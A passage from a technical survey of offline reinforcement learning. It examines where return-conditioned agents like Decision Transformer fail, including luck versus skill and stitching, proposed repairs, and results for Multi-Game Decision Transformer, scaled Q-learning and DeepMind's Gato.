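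Russo also warns that defining success as a high return can conflict with the real objective. In the example with 100 points, asking for 100 doubles the chance of scoring 100, from 0.5% to 1%, but lowers the average return from 5.5 to 1.

### A guarantee with three conditions

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that asking for a return works under certain conditions. They consider a game of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so the return is at most H. The conditions are:

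1. From every starting state, the recorded player achieves exactly the requested return with a probability of at least α.
2. At every step, each action has one usual result, and the probability of any other result is at most ε. The starting state may still be random.
3. The target falls by the amount of each reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer.

Under these conditions, with unlimited data,

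requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

The left side is how far the agent falls short of its target. On the right, ε measures how much chance the game involves. The term 1/α is large when the requested return is rare in the recordings, and a rare return is more likely to come from luck. One factor of H reflects how many steps there are at which something unusual can happen, and the other reflects how many points the agent can lose from a single unusual event.

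For a game of 10 steps with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the bound is 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points out of a possible 10. For 100 steps, it is 120 points, which is more than the highest possible return, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. This is a worst case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples in which the shortfall is about as large as the bound allows.

If ε is 0, the bound is also 0, so the agent plays optimally if the user asks for the best possible return and the recordings contain it. The guarantees for temporal-difference methods don't require a nearly deterministic game or the right target return, but they need other assumptions about how well the network can represent values.

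A better target can't always make up for chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a one-move game with a good action that usually wins and a bad action that usually loses. The recorded player rarely chooses the good one. With a 99% chance of winning for the good action and 1% for the bad one, 10,000 recordings might look like this:

| Action | Times chosen | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
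| Good | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Bad | 9,900 | 99 | 9,801 |

In the recorded games, the good action won 99 of 100 attempts and the bad action won 99 of 9,900. The return is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Because half of the recorded wins came from the bad action, an agent asked for a win chooses the bad action half the time and wins half its games. An agent asked for a loss almost always chooses the bad action. Neither target produces the best policy, always choosing the good action, which wins 99% of games. A method that calculates each action's win rate finds this policy easily.

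Even so, the agent chooses the good action 50% of the time, far more often than the recorded player, who chose it 2% of the time. If the agent could train on recordings of its own games, it would then choose the good action 99% of the time. An offline agent can't do this because it learns only from the games already recorded.

Wang and colleagues ran this game with less extreme odds. In the most lopsided version, the good action won 90% of the time and the recorded player chose it 10% of the time. With 10,000 recorded moves, Decision Transformer, plain cloning and filtered cloning all learned poor policies. Two methods that use learned values came close to the best possible result.

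### Games without chance can need billions of recordings

Even when a game involves no chance, the requested return has to appear in the recordings. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a game in which a high return almost never does. It can be described as a choice between two rooms. Each press of a button earns 1 point in the left room and half a point in the right room. The recorded player presses the button 10% of the time in the left room and 50% of the time in the right room. Once the player does anything else, it can earn no more points.

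The left room is better, but most recordings suggest the opposite. Scoring 3 points takes three presses in a row in the left room, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and six in the right room, which has a probability of 1 in 64. An agent given a target of 3 therefore goes to the right room, as it does for any other whole-number score possible in both rooms.

Only a target above H/2, which is more than the right room can give, makes the agent prefer the left room. The recorded player reaches such a score with a probability of at most 1 in 10^(H/2), so for a 20-step game it would take around 10 billion recordings to expect one example. Temporal-difference learning needs only a few examples of each button press. From these it can learn that a press in the left room earns 1 point and lets the player press again, and then add up the rewards of a long run of presses that no player ever made.

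Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation where a point moves around a plane. Each step in the goal area earns a reward of 1, and each step in the ring around it earns -1. The recordings are random walks, and a walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time in the ring than in the goal. Few recordings, if any, have a positive return, and the return-conditioned agents never learned to achieve one. When the reward increased gradually towards the goal, the agents did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning.

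Value-based methods have weaknesses too. Decision Transformer beat both of the value-based methods in the comparison when the training data was only 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen. The value-based methods did better with 5,000 demonstrations from an expert.

### Combining parts of different recordings

The treasure hunt from the first section shows why return-conditioned agents generally can't stitch. These are the three recordings, with the return-to-go at each decision:

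| Recording | Returns-to-go |
|---|---|
| gate → right → 3 points | 3 |
| gate → left → bridge → north → pit | 0, 0 |
| cellar → up → bridge → south → 10 points | 10, 10 |

The best course from the gate is left and then south, for 10 points. Here is what happens with each possible target:

- With a target of 3, the agent turns right and finds 3 points.
- With a target of 0, it turns left. It has received no reward, so the target at the bridge is still 0, and it goes north into the pit.
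- With a target of 10, it has no example to follow, because no recorded player scored 10 from the gate. The network still outputs an action, but the recordings don't determine which one.

The problem is the label on the left turn, which is 0 because that player later went north, even though the turn led to a bridge from which 10 points were available. Q-learning replaces this label with the value of the best known action at the bridge. This method of working backward from the values of later states is called dynamic programming, and temporal-difference learning is a form of it that learns from samples. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the difference to dynamic programming's ability to pass values from one recorded segment to another.

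Memory of earlier steps can make stitching even harder. Suppose the agent has reached the bridge from the gate and has a target of 10. A network that receives only the current position and the target goes south, like the player from the cellar. Decision Transformer also receives the earlier steps, and the only recorded player who came from the gate went north. In Atari, a longer window probably helps the network identify which player it is imitating, but here the earlier steps lead it to copy a player who made a mistake.

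Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a moving point and a wall. In some recordings, the point moved from the start to the top of the area without reaching the goal. In others, it moved from the left side to the goal. An ordinary return-conditioned network without memory did almost as well as the value-based methods, but Decision Transformer failed completely.

In a harder version, which added recordings that went the wrong way from the start, the network without memory failed too. It had apparently solved the easier version by following the most common route until it reached a place where the target pointed to the goal. One of the two value-based methods also struggled in the harder version.

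### Labelling episodes with average returns

Most proposed fixes estimate the average or best outcome of an action, which Decision Transformer was designed to avoid doing. Some learn these estimates directly from recorded returns, while others use temporal-difference learning.

Paster and colleagues propose a method called ESPER to deal with luck. They prove that a return-conditioned agent can reliably reach a goal only if reaching it doesn't depend on chance. ESPER therefore replaces each episode's return with an average over similar episodes, in three stages:

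1. A network sorts the recorded episodes into groups. Its training rewards groupings that help predict the player's actions and penalises groupings that help predict how the game responds.
2. A second network learns the average return of each group.
3. A return-conditioned policy trains on these averages instead of the original returns.

In the gambling game, the penalty stops the first network from putting winning and losing gambles into separate groups, because the groups would then reveal the outcome. All small gambles get the label −2.5 and all safe actions get 1, so an agent asked for 1 always chooses the safe action.

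Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two larger games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the recordings came from a strong player, and half from one who always dropped pieces into that column and hoped for the best. In a short version of the number puzzle 2048, new tiles appear at random and the player wins by making a tile worth 128. These were the best average returns, where 1 is the maximum:

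| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or at most 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues give two conflicting figures for Decision Transformer in Connect Four, 0.8 in their table and at most 0.2 in their text. The lower figure is more plausible, because an ordinary return-conditioned network scored 0.24. In the game 2048, increasing the training data from 5% of the 5 million recorded steps to all of them did not improve the return-conditioned agent.

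ESPER estimates values by averaging recorded returns, without temporal-difference learning. During training, it also needs a reasonably accurate model of how the game responds. It doesn't solve stitching. In a game without chance, each episode can form its own group and keep its original return, which makes ESPER the same as ordinary return conditioning.

### Forgetting a bad start

*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) shortens the agent's memory to try to make stitching possible. At each step, the network estimates the highest return that followed each possible length of history in the recordings, and the agent keeps the length with the highest estimate. At the bridge in the treasure hunt, the history "gate, left, bridge" led to at most 0 points, while "bridge" alone led to as many as 10, so the agent drops the earlier steps and goes south.

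Dropping history helps only once the agent is at the bridge. At the gate it has no history to drop, and the best recorded return from there is 3, so it would still turn right.

Elastic Decision Transformer estimates the highest return using the same lopsided squared error as implicit Q-learning, but it does so directly from recorded returns. On six sets of robot recordings, it averaged 63.4, compared with 52.5 for Decision Transformer and 66.7 for implicit Q-learning. Most of the improvement over Decision Transformer came from two medium-replay sets. In a separate test on eight sets, the network averaged 71 with an adjustable history and 63 with a fixed history of 20 steps.

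Stitching may not explain the whole gain. Wu and colleagues report that the agent seemed to stitch less often on the medium-replay recordings, although it improved most there. They also trained one network on 20 Atari games, and it outscored a Decision Transformer trained on the same games in 15.

### Adding a critic

The critic-guided version by Wang and colleagues keeps the transformer but adds a value network, or critic, that learns the average and spread of the returns that follow each action. The policy then trains both to copy the recorded action and to choose actions whose estimated average return meets or exceeds the target. In the example with 100 points, the critic would estimate the risky action at 1 point, so a target of 100 would no longer make that action look good.

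This critic also learns from recorded returns, without temporal-difference learning. On the nine standard robot tasks, the combined agent averaged 82.4, while Decision Transformer averaged 77.7 in the same study. About 70% of the difference came from one task, Hopper with medium recordings, where the score rose from 67.5 to 96.9. When the whole reward was moved to the end of the episode, the combined agent's average lead over Decision Transformer fell from 4.7 points to 2.6.

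Adding learned values doesn't always help. Q-learning Decision Transformer, proposed by Yamagata and colleagues, uses CQL to relabel the recorded returns before training. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, it averaged 45.5 on the six robot sets, 7 points below the original Decision Transformer. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because the targets during play don't match the relabelled returns used in training.

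### A repair with a proof

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reset the target at every step instead of only subtracting the rewards received. The new target is the best return-to-go that any recorded player achieved from the current state. They prove that in games without chance, this does at least as well as any fixed starting target taken from the recordings.

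In the treasure hunt, the new rule gives the correct target at the bridge, 10. But at the gate it gives 3, so the agent turns right and never reaches the bridge. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second procedure that relabels the recordings before training. It replaces the return-to-go of a step with the reward plus the best return-to-go recorded from the next state, if that sum is higher. The left turn at the gate gets the label 0 + 10 = 10. After training on the relabeled recordings, the agent sets its target at the gate to 10, turns left and goes south.

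For a game of H steps, again without chance, H − 1 rounds of relabelling are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions. The new label is the same as the Q-learning target in the first section with γ set to 1, so the guarantee for stitching comes from bringing back the calculation that return conditioning had left out. Liu and colleagues present the method as an extension of return conditioning towards dynamic programming, and stress that each round needs only the labels from the previous round, not the true optimal values. But Q-learning also starts with provisional values and improves them step by step.

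In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used the simpler method without relabelling. They also tried a version that adds Q-values learned by dynamic programming. The maze in this table is a medium-sized one in which a simulated ant has to find its way to a goal, a task that calls for stitching:

| Method | Average over nine robot tasks | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 0 |
| Best recorded return as target | 76.4 | 3.4 |
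| Best recorded return plus learned Q-values | 85.0 | 48.4 |

On the robot tasks, the better target makes little difference to the transformer's performance. In the maze, almost all of the improvement comes from the learned Q-values.

Chance remains a problem for this approach because the best recorded return from a state, which the agent would use as its target, may come from a lucky gamble. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that return-conditioned methods can fail in games of chance and call a theoretical solution an open problem.

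### How random the Atari recordings are

Researchers disagree about whether Atari games involve enough chance for luck to matter. Paster and colleagues call them near-deterministic and count them among the benchmarks that hide the problem. But the DQN-replay recordings, which Chen and colleagues used for Decision Transformer and Wu and colleagues used for their 20 games, contain randomness from "sticky actions", a setting that repeated the previous action with 25% probability at each step.

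In the theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, sticky actions correspond to an ε of up to 0.25. At 0.25, the bound is higher than the maximum possible return in any game of two or more steps, so it offers no guarantee for Atari.

Decision Transformer still plays Breakout and Pong well, probably because a repeated action lasts only a fifteenth of a second and the player can usually correct it on the next step. An episode contains many such accidents, so their effects should partly cancel out, whereas a single random draw decides the whole return in the gambling game. The recorded players also differ widely in ability, so a high score probably depends more on skill than on luck.

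Atari recordings are therefore a weak test of whether an agent can tell luck from skill. Test games can also run without sticky actions, so the recordings alone don't show how much chance an agent faced during testing. Paster and colleagues did not run ESPER on Atari. That test would have given some indication of how many points return-conditioned agents lose there by copying lucky play.

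## Multi-Game Decision Transformer: one network for 41 Atari games

Chen and colleagues trained a separate Decision Transformer for each Atari game and chose its target score by hand. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network on 41 games and had it predict suitable targets. Their agent, built at Google, reached 126% of human level on an aggregate measure, compared with 101% for the recordings it learned from. They also reported that conservative Q-learning (CQL) did not improve with larger networks. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) responded in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* with a value-based agent that does improve with size and learns much better from poor recordings.

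### Four frames in 156 tokens

The training data come from the DQN-replay recordings. Lee and colleagues picked 46 games in which DQN clearly beats random play. They trained on 41 and held back Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner to test how well the network adapts to new games. For each training game they used 50 million steps from each of two DQN agents, 4.1 billion steps in all, without filtering out bad play.

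Each step becomes 39 tokens. The screen is reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels and split into 36 square patches, with one token per patch. The other three tokens are the return-to-go, the action and the reward. The context window holds four steps, or 156 tokens, which cover about a quarter of a second of play. The original Decision Transformer's window covered about two seconds in most games.

All the games share one set of 18 actions. Their scores are harder to put on a common scale, because one game may award a single point for a hit and another hundreds. Lee and colleagues therefore reduce every reward to −1, 0 or 1. They count the return-to-go in these units and round it to a whole number from −20 to 100, a range that covers most of the recordings. The input includes no token identifying the game, so the network has to infer it from the picture.

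They trained networks with 10, 40 and 200 million parameters. The largest took eight days on 64 of Google's TPU chips.

### Why the return comes after the observation

The original Decision Transformer receives its tokens in the order return-to-go, observation, action. The multi-game version changes the order:

36 screen patches, return-to-go, action, reward

In the original order, the return-to-go comes before the current screen, and a user has to supply it. In the new order, it comes after the screen's 36 patches, so the network can predict it by giving a probability to each of the 121 possible returns. The network then predicts the action from the screen and the return, and finally the reward. It doesn't predict the next screen, so it can't simulate the game.

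In *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Xu and Lee (2022) explain that the change was needed because earlier agents required someone to work out a plausible range of returns for every game, which becomes impractical with many games. A target of 90 is reasonable in Breakout but impossible in Pong, where the highest possible score is 21.

The predicted return is a kind of value estimate, since it reflects how much the recorded players went on to score from similar screens. But the network makes this estimate before it chooses an action, and it does not compare actions as Q-learning does.

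### Expert action inference

If the agent sampled a return from these predictions and then an action to match, it would be doing plain behavioural cloning, copying good and bad players in the proportions in which they appear in the data. Lee and colleagues avoid this by shifting the predictions towards high returns, a procedure they call expert action inference. They adapted the idea from language models, where a classifier can steer the output towards text with a desired property. Chen and colleagues did something similar in their shortest-path problem but not on Atari.

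Here the classifier is only a formula. It assumes that play is more likely to be expert play if the return R is high:

P(expert | R) ∝ exp(κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

R_low is −20, R_high is 100, and κ sets the strength of the preference. Lee and colleagues use κ = 10. By Bayes' rule, the agent should then draw its target from

P(R | expert) ∝ P(R) · exp(10 · (R + 20) / 120)

where P(R) is the network's own prediction from the current window. Every 12 extra points multiply the weight of a return by e, or about 2.7. The top of the scale gets about 22,000 times the multiplier of the bottom.

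Suppose the network considers only three returns possible:

| Return-to-go | Network's probability | Multiplier | Product | Probability of drawing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 79.99% | e³ ≈ 20 | 16.1 | 16% |
| 52 | 20% | e⁶ ≈ 403 | 80.7 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.01% | e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 | 2.2 | 2% |

The agent will usually pick a return of 52, which is well above the most common result but still plausible. A return of 100 has by far the largest multiplier, but the network gives it such a low probability that the agent rarely picks it.

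This works only if the network's probabilities are accurate. If it gave 100 a probability of 1% and 16 a probability of 79%, the product for 100 would be 220, and the agent would target 100 about 70% of the time.

The agent then draws an action to match the target and plays it. At the next step it draws a new target based on the new screen, whereas the original Decision Transformer keeps subtracting rewards from its starting target. The new target can therefore fall if the position gets worse. The formula is used only during play, so training stays the same. Lee and colleagues also tried drawing 128 returns from the network and keeping the highest, which worked about as well and needs no κ.

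Expert action inference does not solve the problem of lucky wins, because it changes only the choice of target.

### Results on the training games

The aggregate score is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. The 200-million-parameter network scored 126%. Agents trained on a single game did better, but among agents that play all the games, the network ranked first, followed by a Q-learning agent that learned by playing.

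The aggregate hides large differences between games. Here are some raw scores, with the human scores that Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues list:

| Game | Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Cloning | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 291 | 186 | 31 |
| Demon Attack | 23,768 | 7,871 | 1,971 |
| Qbert | 13,734 | 11,277 | 13,455 |
| Seaquest | 5,174 | 1,176 | 42,055 |
| Amidar | 102 | 101 | 1,720 |
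| Bank Heist | 5 | 63 | 753 |

The network beats the human score in 19 of the 40 games in that list that have one, which is fewer than half, even though its aggregate score is 126%. Its Qbert score is still much higher than that of the original Decision Transformer, which reached only 15% of human level in that game with 500,000 recorded steps.

The cloning agent in the table is the same transformer without the return. Lee and colleagues report that the return-conditioned version beat the cloning agent in 31 of the 41 games, although it has the higher score in 35 games in their table of raw scores. On either count, asking for a high return helps in most games.

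Scores rose with each increase in network size. The 40-million-parameter network averaged 95% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Lee and colleagues trained the largest network, with 200 million parameters, only once, but it scored 31 points higher, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Keeping the bad play

Filtered cloning had failed when trained on 1% of the Atari recordings, possibly for lack of data. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with far more data. They kept the top 10% of episodes in each game and trained 40-million-parameter networks on them.

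With this much data, filtering did improve cloning. But the Decision Transformer trained on all the recordings beat filtered cloning, and it did worse when trained only on the filtered ones. So scarce data doesn't fully explain its advantage on Atari. Lee and colleagues suggest that weak play is more varied than expert play and may teach the network the consequences of bad decisions. Xu and Lee contrast this with Gato, which covers a wider range of tasks but learned from expert behaviour.

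### Learning new games

To test transfer, Lee and colleagues continued training the network separately on each of the five held-out games. They used 1% of one DQN agent's recordings, about 500,000 steps covering play of every quality. The Decision Transformer did better than CQL with the same pretraining. It also beat three methods that first learn to represent the screen and then clone the recorded actions. Larger Decision Transformers adapted better, while CQL's results varied irregularly with size.

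Every pretrained agent beat a CQL agent trained from scratch. Lee and colleagues did not include a Decision Transformer without pretraining, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of pretraining on the other 41 games from that of the method itself. The comparison also doesn't test whether the network can play a new game without further training.

### Does the agent play better than its recordings?

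Lee and colleagues conclude that their best agents can outperform the data they learned from. The comparison of 126% with 101% supports this only in a weak sense, because the recordings include play by beginners as well as by fully trained agents. Beating the overall level of such a mixture is much easier than beating its best players.

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* also compares the agent's best play with the best recorded score in each game. The agent played 16 episodes per game, and the comparison used only the top three. In a number of games, these scored well above the best recorded score. The agent can therefore sometimes exceed the best examples it learned from, but a typical episode could still fall short.

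The test conditions also favoured the agent. The recordings by Agarwal and colleagues include sticky actions, which randomly repeat the player's previous action, but Lee and colleagues turned these off during testing to reduce variation between episodes. An agent as skilled as a recorded player would probably score higher because the game always carried out its chosen action.

The 126% comes from a single training run of the largest network. The 40-million-parameter network averaged 95% over five runs, below the recordings' 101%.

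### Better targets for the same network

A single fixed formula is unlikely to suit all 41 games. In *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) took the published 200-million-parameter network and changed only the method for choosing target returns. In the two games whose targets they plot, the original formula could produce target returns between 60 and 100 that never occur in the recordings. This is the failure in the example above, where the multiplier outweighs a probability that should have been smaller.

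For each game, the replacement method calculates what share of the recorded episodes with a given return came from the last 10% of a DQN agent's training. It uses this share as the probability of expert play, so a return that no recorded player achieved gets no weight. It also compares the network's predicted returns with those in the recordings, and relies more on the recordings if the two differ.

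They tested each version on 39 games, with 50 episodes per game:

| Way of choosing the target | Aggregate score |
|---|---|
| Original formula | 135% |
| Expert share from the recordings | 161% |
| Corrected return predictions | 137% |
| Both changes | 173% |

With both changes, scores rose by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in four. Most of the improvement came from replacing the exponential formula. The network's weights were the same throughout, so the original results partly understated what it had learned.

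Better targets did not help in every game. In five, including Bank Heist and Time Pilot, the network scored below random play with either method. The new method is also more complicated than the original, because it requires specifying which game is being played and which recordings count as expert play.

### A value-based agent that grows

Lee and colleagues blamed CQL's poor results with large networks on temporal-difference learning, which they considered unstable at that size. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues instead blamed Impala, the image network that Lee and colleagues had used with CQL. A return-conditioned agent built on Impala also performed worse as the network grew, even though it used no temporal-difference learning, so the learning method could not be the whole explanation.

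Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues kept CQL's pessimism about unseen actions but made three main changes, and called the result scaled Q-learning:

- They replaced Impala with a modified ResNet, a standard design from image recognition.
- Instead of a single number for the value of an action, the network predicts probabilities for 51 possible values. It trains with the same kind of loss that language models use to predict the next token.
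- A normalisation step rescales the network's internal description of each screen to a fixed length, which makes training more stable.

With these changes, performance rose with network size. They then compared an 80-million-parameter version with the 200-million-parameter Decision Transformer on 40 of the 41 games. In one test, both learned from recordings of the DQN agents' whole training. In the other, they learned from only the first 20%, before the DQN agents had become good players. These are the interquartile means:

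| Training data | Recordings | Decision Transformer | Scaled Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training history | 93.5% | 111.8% | 114.1% |
| First 20% | 51% | 30.6% | 77.8% |

Trained on the full recordings, the two agents score nearly the same, although scaled Q-learning has a clearer lead in the median game, at 98.9% against 78.2%. Trained on the early recordings, scaled Q-learning scores 2.5 times as much as the Decision Transformer. It also scores far above the recorded play, while the Decision Transformer scores well below it. This is strong evidence against a general claim that the Decision Transformer outperforms its data.

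Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to stitching, which an agent needs if it has only weak players to learn from. Unsuitable targets may also explain some of it. The early recordings contain fewer high returns, so a formula that favours returns near 100 is more likely to set a target that is absent from the network's training data.

In their other experiments, going back to a single number and a squared-error loss lowered the median score from 98.9% to 59.5%. Removing the pessimism brought back the overestimation problem from the treasure hunt, lowering the interquartile mean from 114.1% to 13.5% and leaving scores in many games below those of random play.

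On the five held-out games, pretraining with scaled Q-learning on other games gave scores 82% higher on average than other methods, including the Decision Transformer, and 45% higher than training the same network from scratch.

The comparison has limits. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues trained each main agent only once and also tested without sticky actions. Their network has a separate output layer for each game, so the program must specify which game is running. The Decision Transformer doesn't need this information.

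*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) later improved the method by changing only the loss. The network learns a single expected value for each action, but the training target spreads that value over several neighbouring points on the scale. On the same 40 games, this raised the best earlier multi-game score by about 45%, again with 80 million parameters. With an ordinary squared-error loss, making the network larger helped little. The difficulty with large value networks therefore seems to come partly from how they represent numbers, not only from temporal-difference learning.

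Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024) got a different ranking in *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*. They trained both agents on 15 games with a random 10% of the recordings and the same number of training steps. The Decision Transformer scored 49.8% and scaled Q-learning 42.0%, while their own agent JOWA, which uses a world model, scored 78.9%. In the median game, the first two were almost equal, at 39.1% and 38.7%.

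This result is consistent with the large gap on the early recordings, because a random 10% of the data still includes play by fully trained agents, which a return-conditioned network can copy. Cheng and colleagues also had to reproduce scaled Q-learning, because the published code did not run as released. When the recordings include good players, the choice between the two methods seems to matter less than the details of training. Scaled Q-learning has its clearest advantage on recordings without good players.

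## Gato: one network for 604 tasks

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer plays only Atari games. DeepMind's Gato also controls robot arms, explores 3D mazes, captions images and holds simple conversations, all with the same weights. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gato trained on 604 tasks and scored above 50% on over 450 of them, on a scale where random play is 0% and the expert it copied is 100%. There is much less evidence that training on so many tasks helps an agent learn a new one.

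### Turning everything into tokens

A language model receives text as a sequence of numbered word pieces. Reed and colleagues put all their other data into a similar form:

| Data | Tokens | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | One per word or piece of a word | 0 to 31,999 |
| Button presses and other whole numbers | One per value | 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint angles, torques and other continuous values | One per value, rounded to one of 1,024 bins | 32,000 to 33,023 |
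| Images | One per patch of 16 × 16 pixels | None, because a small image network processes the pixels |

Gato uses the same token numbers for button presses and text, so token 4 can stand for a piece of a word or a push on the joystick. The network has to infer from the context which should come next.

A torque is the turning force on a robot's joint. In Gato's data, torques and other continuous actions lie between −1 and 1, and the bins divide that range evenly. A torque of 0.3 falls in bin 665, so it becomes token 32,665. Sensor readings can be much larger, so a formula first squeezes them into the same range:

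F(x) = sign(x) · log(100·|x| + 1) / log(25,601)

A reading of 10 becomes 0.68, 100 becomes 0.91 and 256 becomes 1, so small readings get much finer bins than large ones. The program clips readings above 256 to 1.

Here is one step of an Atari game, assuming a screen of 80 × 64 pixels, a size that Reed and colleagues use to illustrate their method:

1. The program cuts the screen into four rows of five patches, which gives 20 tokens. The image network turns each patch into a list of 2,048 numbers and adds a code for its position on the screen.
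2. A separator token marks the end of the observation.
3. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program draws one, such as 4.
4. The program translates the 4 back into a joystick movement and sends it to the game. The game returns a new screen, and the next step begins.

The whole step takes 22 tokens, so the context window of 1,024 tokens holds 46 such steps. Larger images can take more than 100 tokens each, which leaves room for ten steps at most. A robot arm needs several action tokens per step, one for each value it sets, and the network produces them one after another.

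### A loss that skips the pictures

The transformer has 1.18 billion parameters, about six times as many as the largest Multi-Game Decision Transformer. Reed and colleagues trained it for four days on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The loss for one sequence is

Loss = −Σ m(l) · log p(token l | tokens 1 to l − 1)

where m(l) is 1 if token l is text or a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. In the Atari step, the 20 patches and the separator have m = 0, so only the button press counts. In a web page, every word counts.

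Gato therefore learns to predict text and actions, but not images, joint angles or other non-text observations. It receives the screen as input but does not learn to predict the next one, so it is not a world model and cannot compare predicted futures before it acts. Reed and colleagues mention predicting observations as possible future work.

The sequence also contains no return, so a user can't ask Gato for a high score as they can with Decision Transformer. The quality of its play depends on which recordings it copies. Reed and colleagues kept only episodes with at least 80% of the expert's return. They define that return as the expert's best average over a long run of consecutive episodes, so if the average was 500 points, the cutoff is 400. Gato is therefore a very large-scale version of the filtered behaviour cloning described in the first section.

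The filter seems to have been strict. Reed and colleagues recorded about 20,000 episodes per Atari game throughout the expert's training, but list only 63,400 training episodes for 51 games, or about 1,240 per game. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, had got better results by keeping the weak play. Reed and colleagues did use the return as an input in one experiment, when they trained Gato further on the robot arm.

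### Prompting with a demonstration

Some tasks look alike and use the same actions. For instance, two tasks with a simulated arm may start from nearly the same position but have different goals. Gato receives no task number, so Reed and colleagues show it an example of the task, much as a user might show a language model a sample answer.

During training, a quarter of the sequences begin with an excerpt from another episode of the same task by the same player. Half of these excerpts come from the end of the episode, where the goal is often visible, and the rest come from anywhere in it. When Gato plays, its sequence starts with the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration. The demonstration reduces self-delusion, in which a network treats its own earlier actions as evidence about which task it is doing.

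### Who made the recordings

Almost all of the control data come from other artificial agents, most of which specialize in a single task. For Atari and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Reed and colleagues used Muesli (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021). Muesli learns a model of the game and uses it during training to look one step ahead and estimate the value of each action, but it plays without searching. Looking ahead therefore helped shape the recorded play, although Gato only learned to copy the actions.

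Hessel and colleagues report that Muesli reached a median score of 1,041% of human level on 57 Atari games, almost the same as MuZero, which uses search. On a small Go board, Muesli did worse than a similar agent that used search.

In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, the expert is a built-in program with access to information hidden from Gato. In DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D levels, the expert is an agent that trained on 18 levels and then played another 237 without further training. Scoring 90% of the expert's return on those 237 levels may therefore be easier than in a game the expert had practiced for a long time.

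Reed and colleagues point out that large collections of recorded actions are much harder to find than text. They suggest YouTube and Twitch videos as a future source, an idea used in later agents trained on human play.

### How well Gato plays

These are average scores for nine of the groups of tasks, as a percentage of the expert's score:

| Group | Tasks | Gato's score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 46 | 93.2% |
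| DeepMind Lab | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0% |
| Sokoban | 1 | 68.0% |
| Control Suite (simulated bodies), from measurements | 30 | 63.6% |
| Procgen (games with randomly generated levels) | 16 | 60.8% |
| Atari, 28 extra games | 28 | 57.8% |
| Atari, 51 standard games | 51 | 30.9% |
| Control Suite, from images | 28 | 26.3% |

The total of 604 is probably the sum of the 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text and images that Reed and colleagues list, though they don't say so. Many of the tasks are closely related. DeepMind Lab accounts for 254, and another 110 are four versions of roughly the same 30 Control Suite tasks, with different inputs or slightly altered bodies.

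In the standard Atari games, Gato averages less than a third of the expert's score. But the experts play so far above human level that Gato still matches or beats the average human in 23 of the 51 games and more than doubles the human score in 11.

Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on the 51 Atari games alone. It reached human level in 44 games. In the other seven, the experts it imitated had themselves scored below the average human. Imitation therefore reached human level wherever the recorded play did. Learning all the other tasks at the same time kept Gato below human level in about half of those 44 games.

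Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network might close the gap. Gato may also have trained too little on the standard Atari games, which made up only 9.5% of its training data.

The Sokoban result is harder to interpret. A player has to think ahead because a box pushed into a corner can't come out again. Sokoban made up only 1.33% of Gato's training data, and Gato reached 68% of the expert's score. This shows that a network trained to copy can pick up much of an expert's skill at such a task. But the figure isn't the share of puzzles solved, and it doesn't show whether the network works out future moves internally or recognises positions similar to those in the recordings.

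Gato's captions and conversations are basic. Reed and colleagues say that its replies in conversation are usually relevant but often superficial or wrong.

### Three sizes and a slow robot

To test the effect of size, Reed and colleagues trained versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same amount of training, the larger networks scored higher on average across the control tasks. The networks had trained on these tasks, so the result is only weak evidence of how size affects performance on new ones.

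DeepMind stopped at 1.18 billion parameters because Gato had to control a real robot arm. The arm needs a new command 20 times a second, and even this network took about a hundredth of a second too long on the lab's graphics cards. To get that close, DeepMind had the network produce all parts of an action at once and cut its context to a single step, so Gato had no memory of earlier steps when controlling the real arm.

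The arm's main task was to stack a red block on a blue one. With block shapes it had not seen in training, Gato succeeded about as often as an agent built only for stacking, which was also trained by filtered cloning.

### Learning new tasks

If broad training gives a network general skills, it should learn a new task from fewer examples. Reed and colleagues tested this by leaving four tasks out of the training data. They then trained the 364-million-parameter version further on 1 to 1,000 demonstrations of each task and compared it with three other networks: one pretrained only on related tasks, one pretrained only on text and images, and one with no pretraining.

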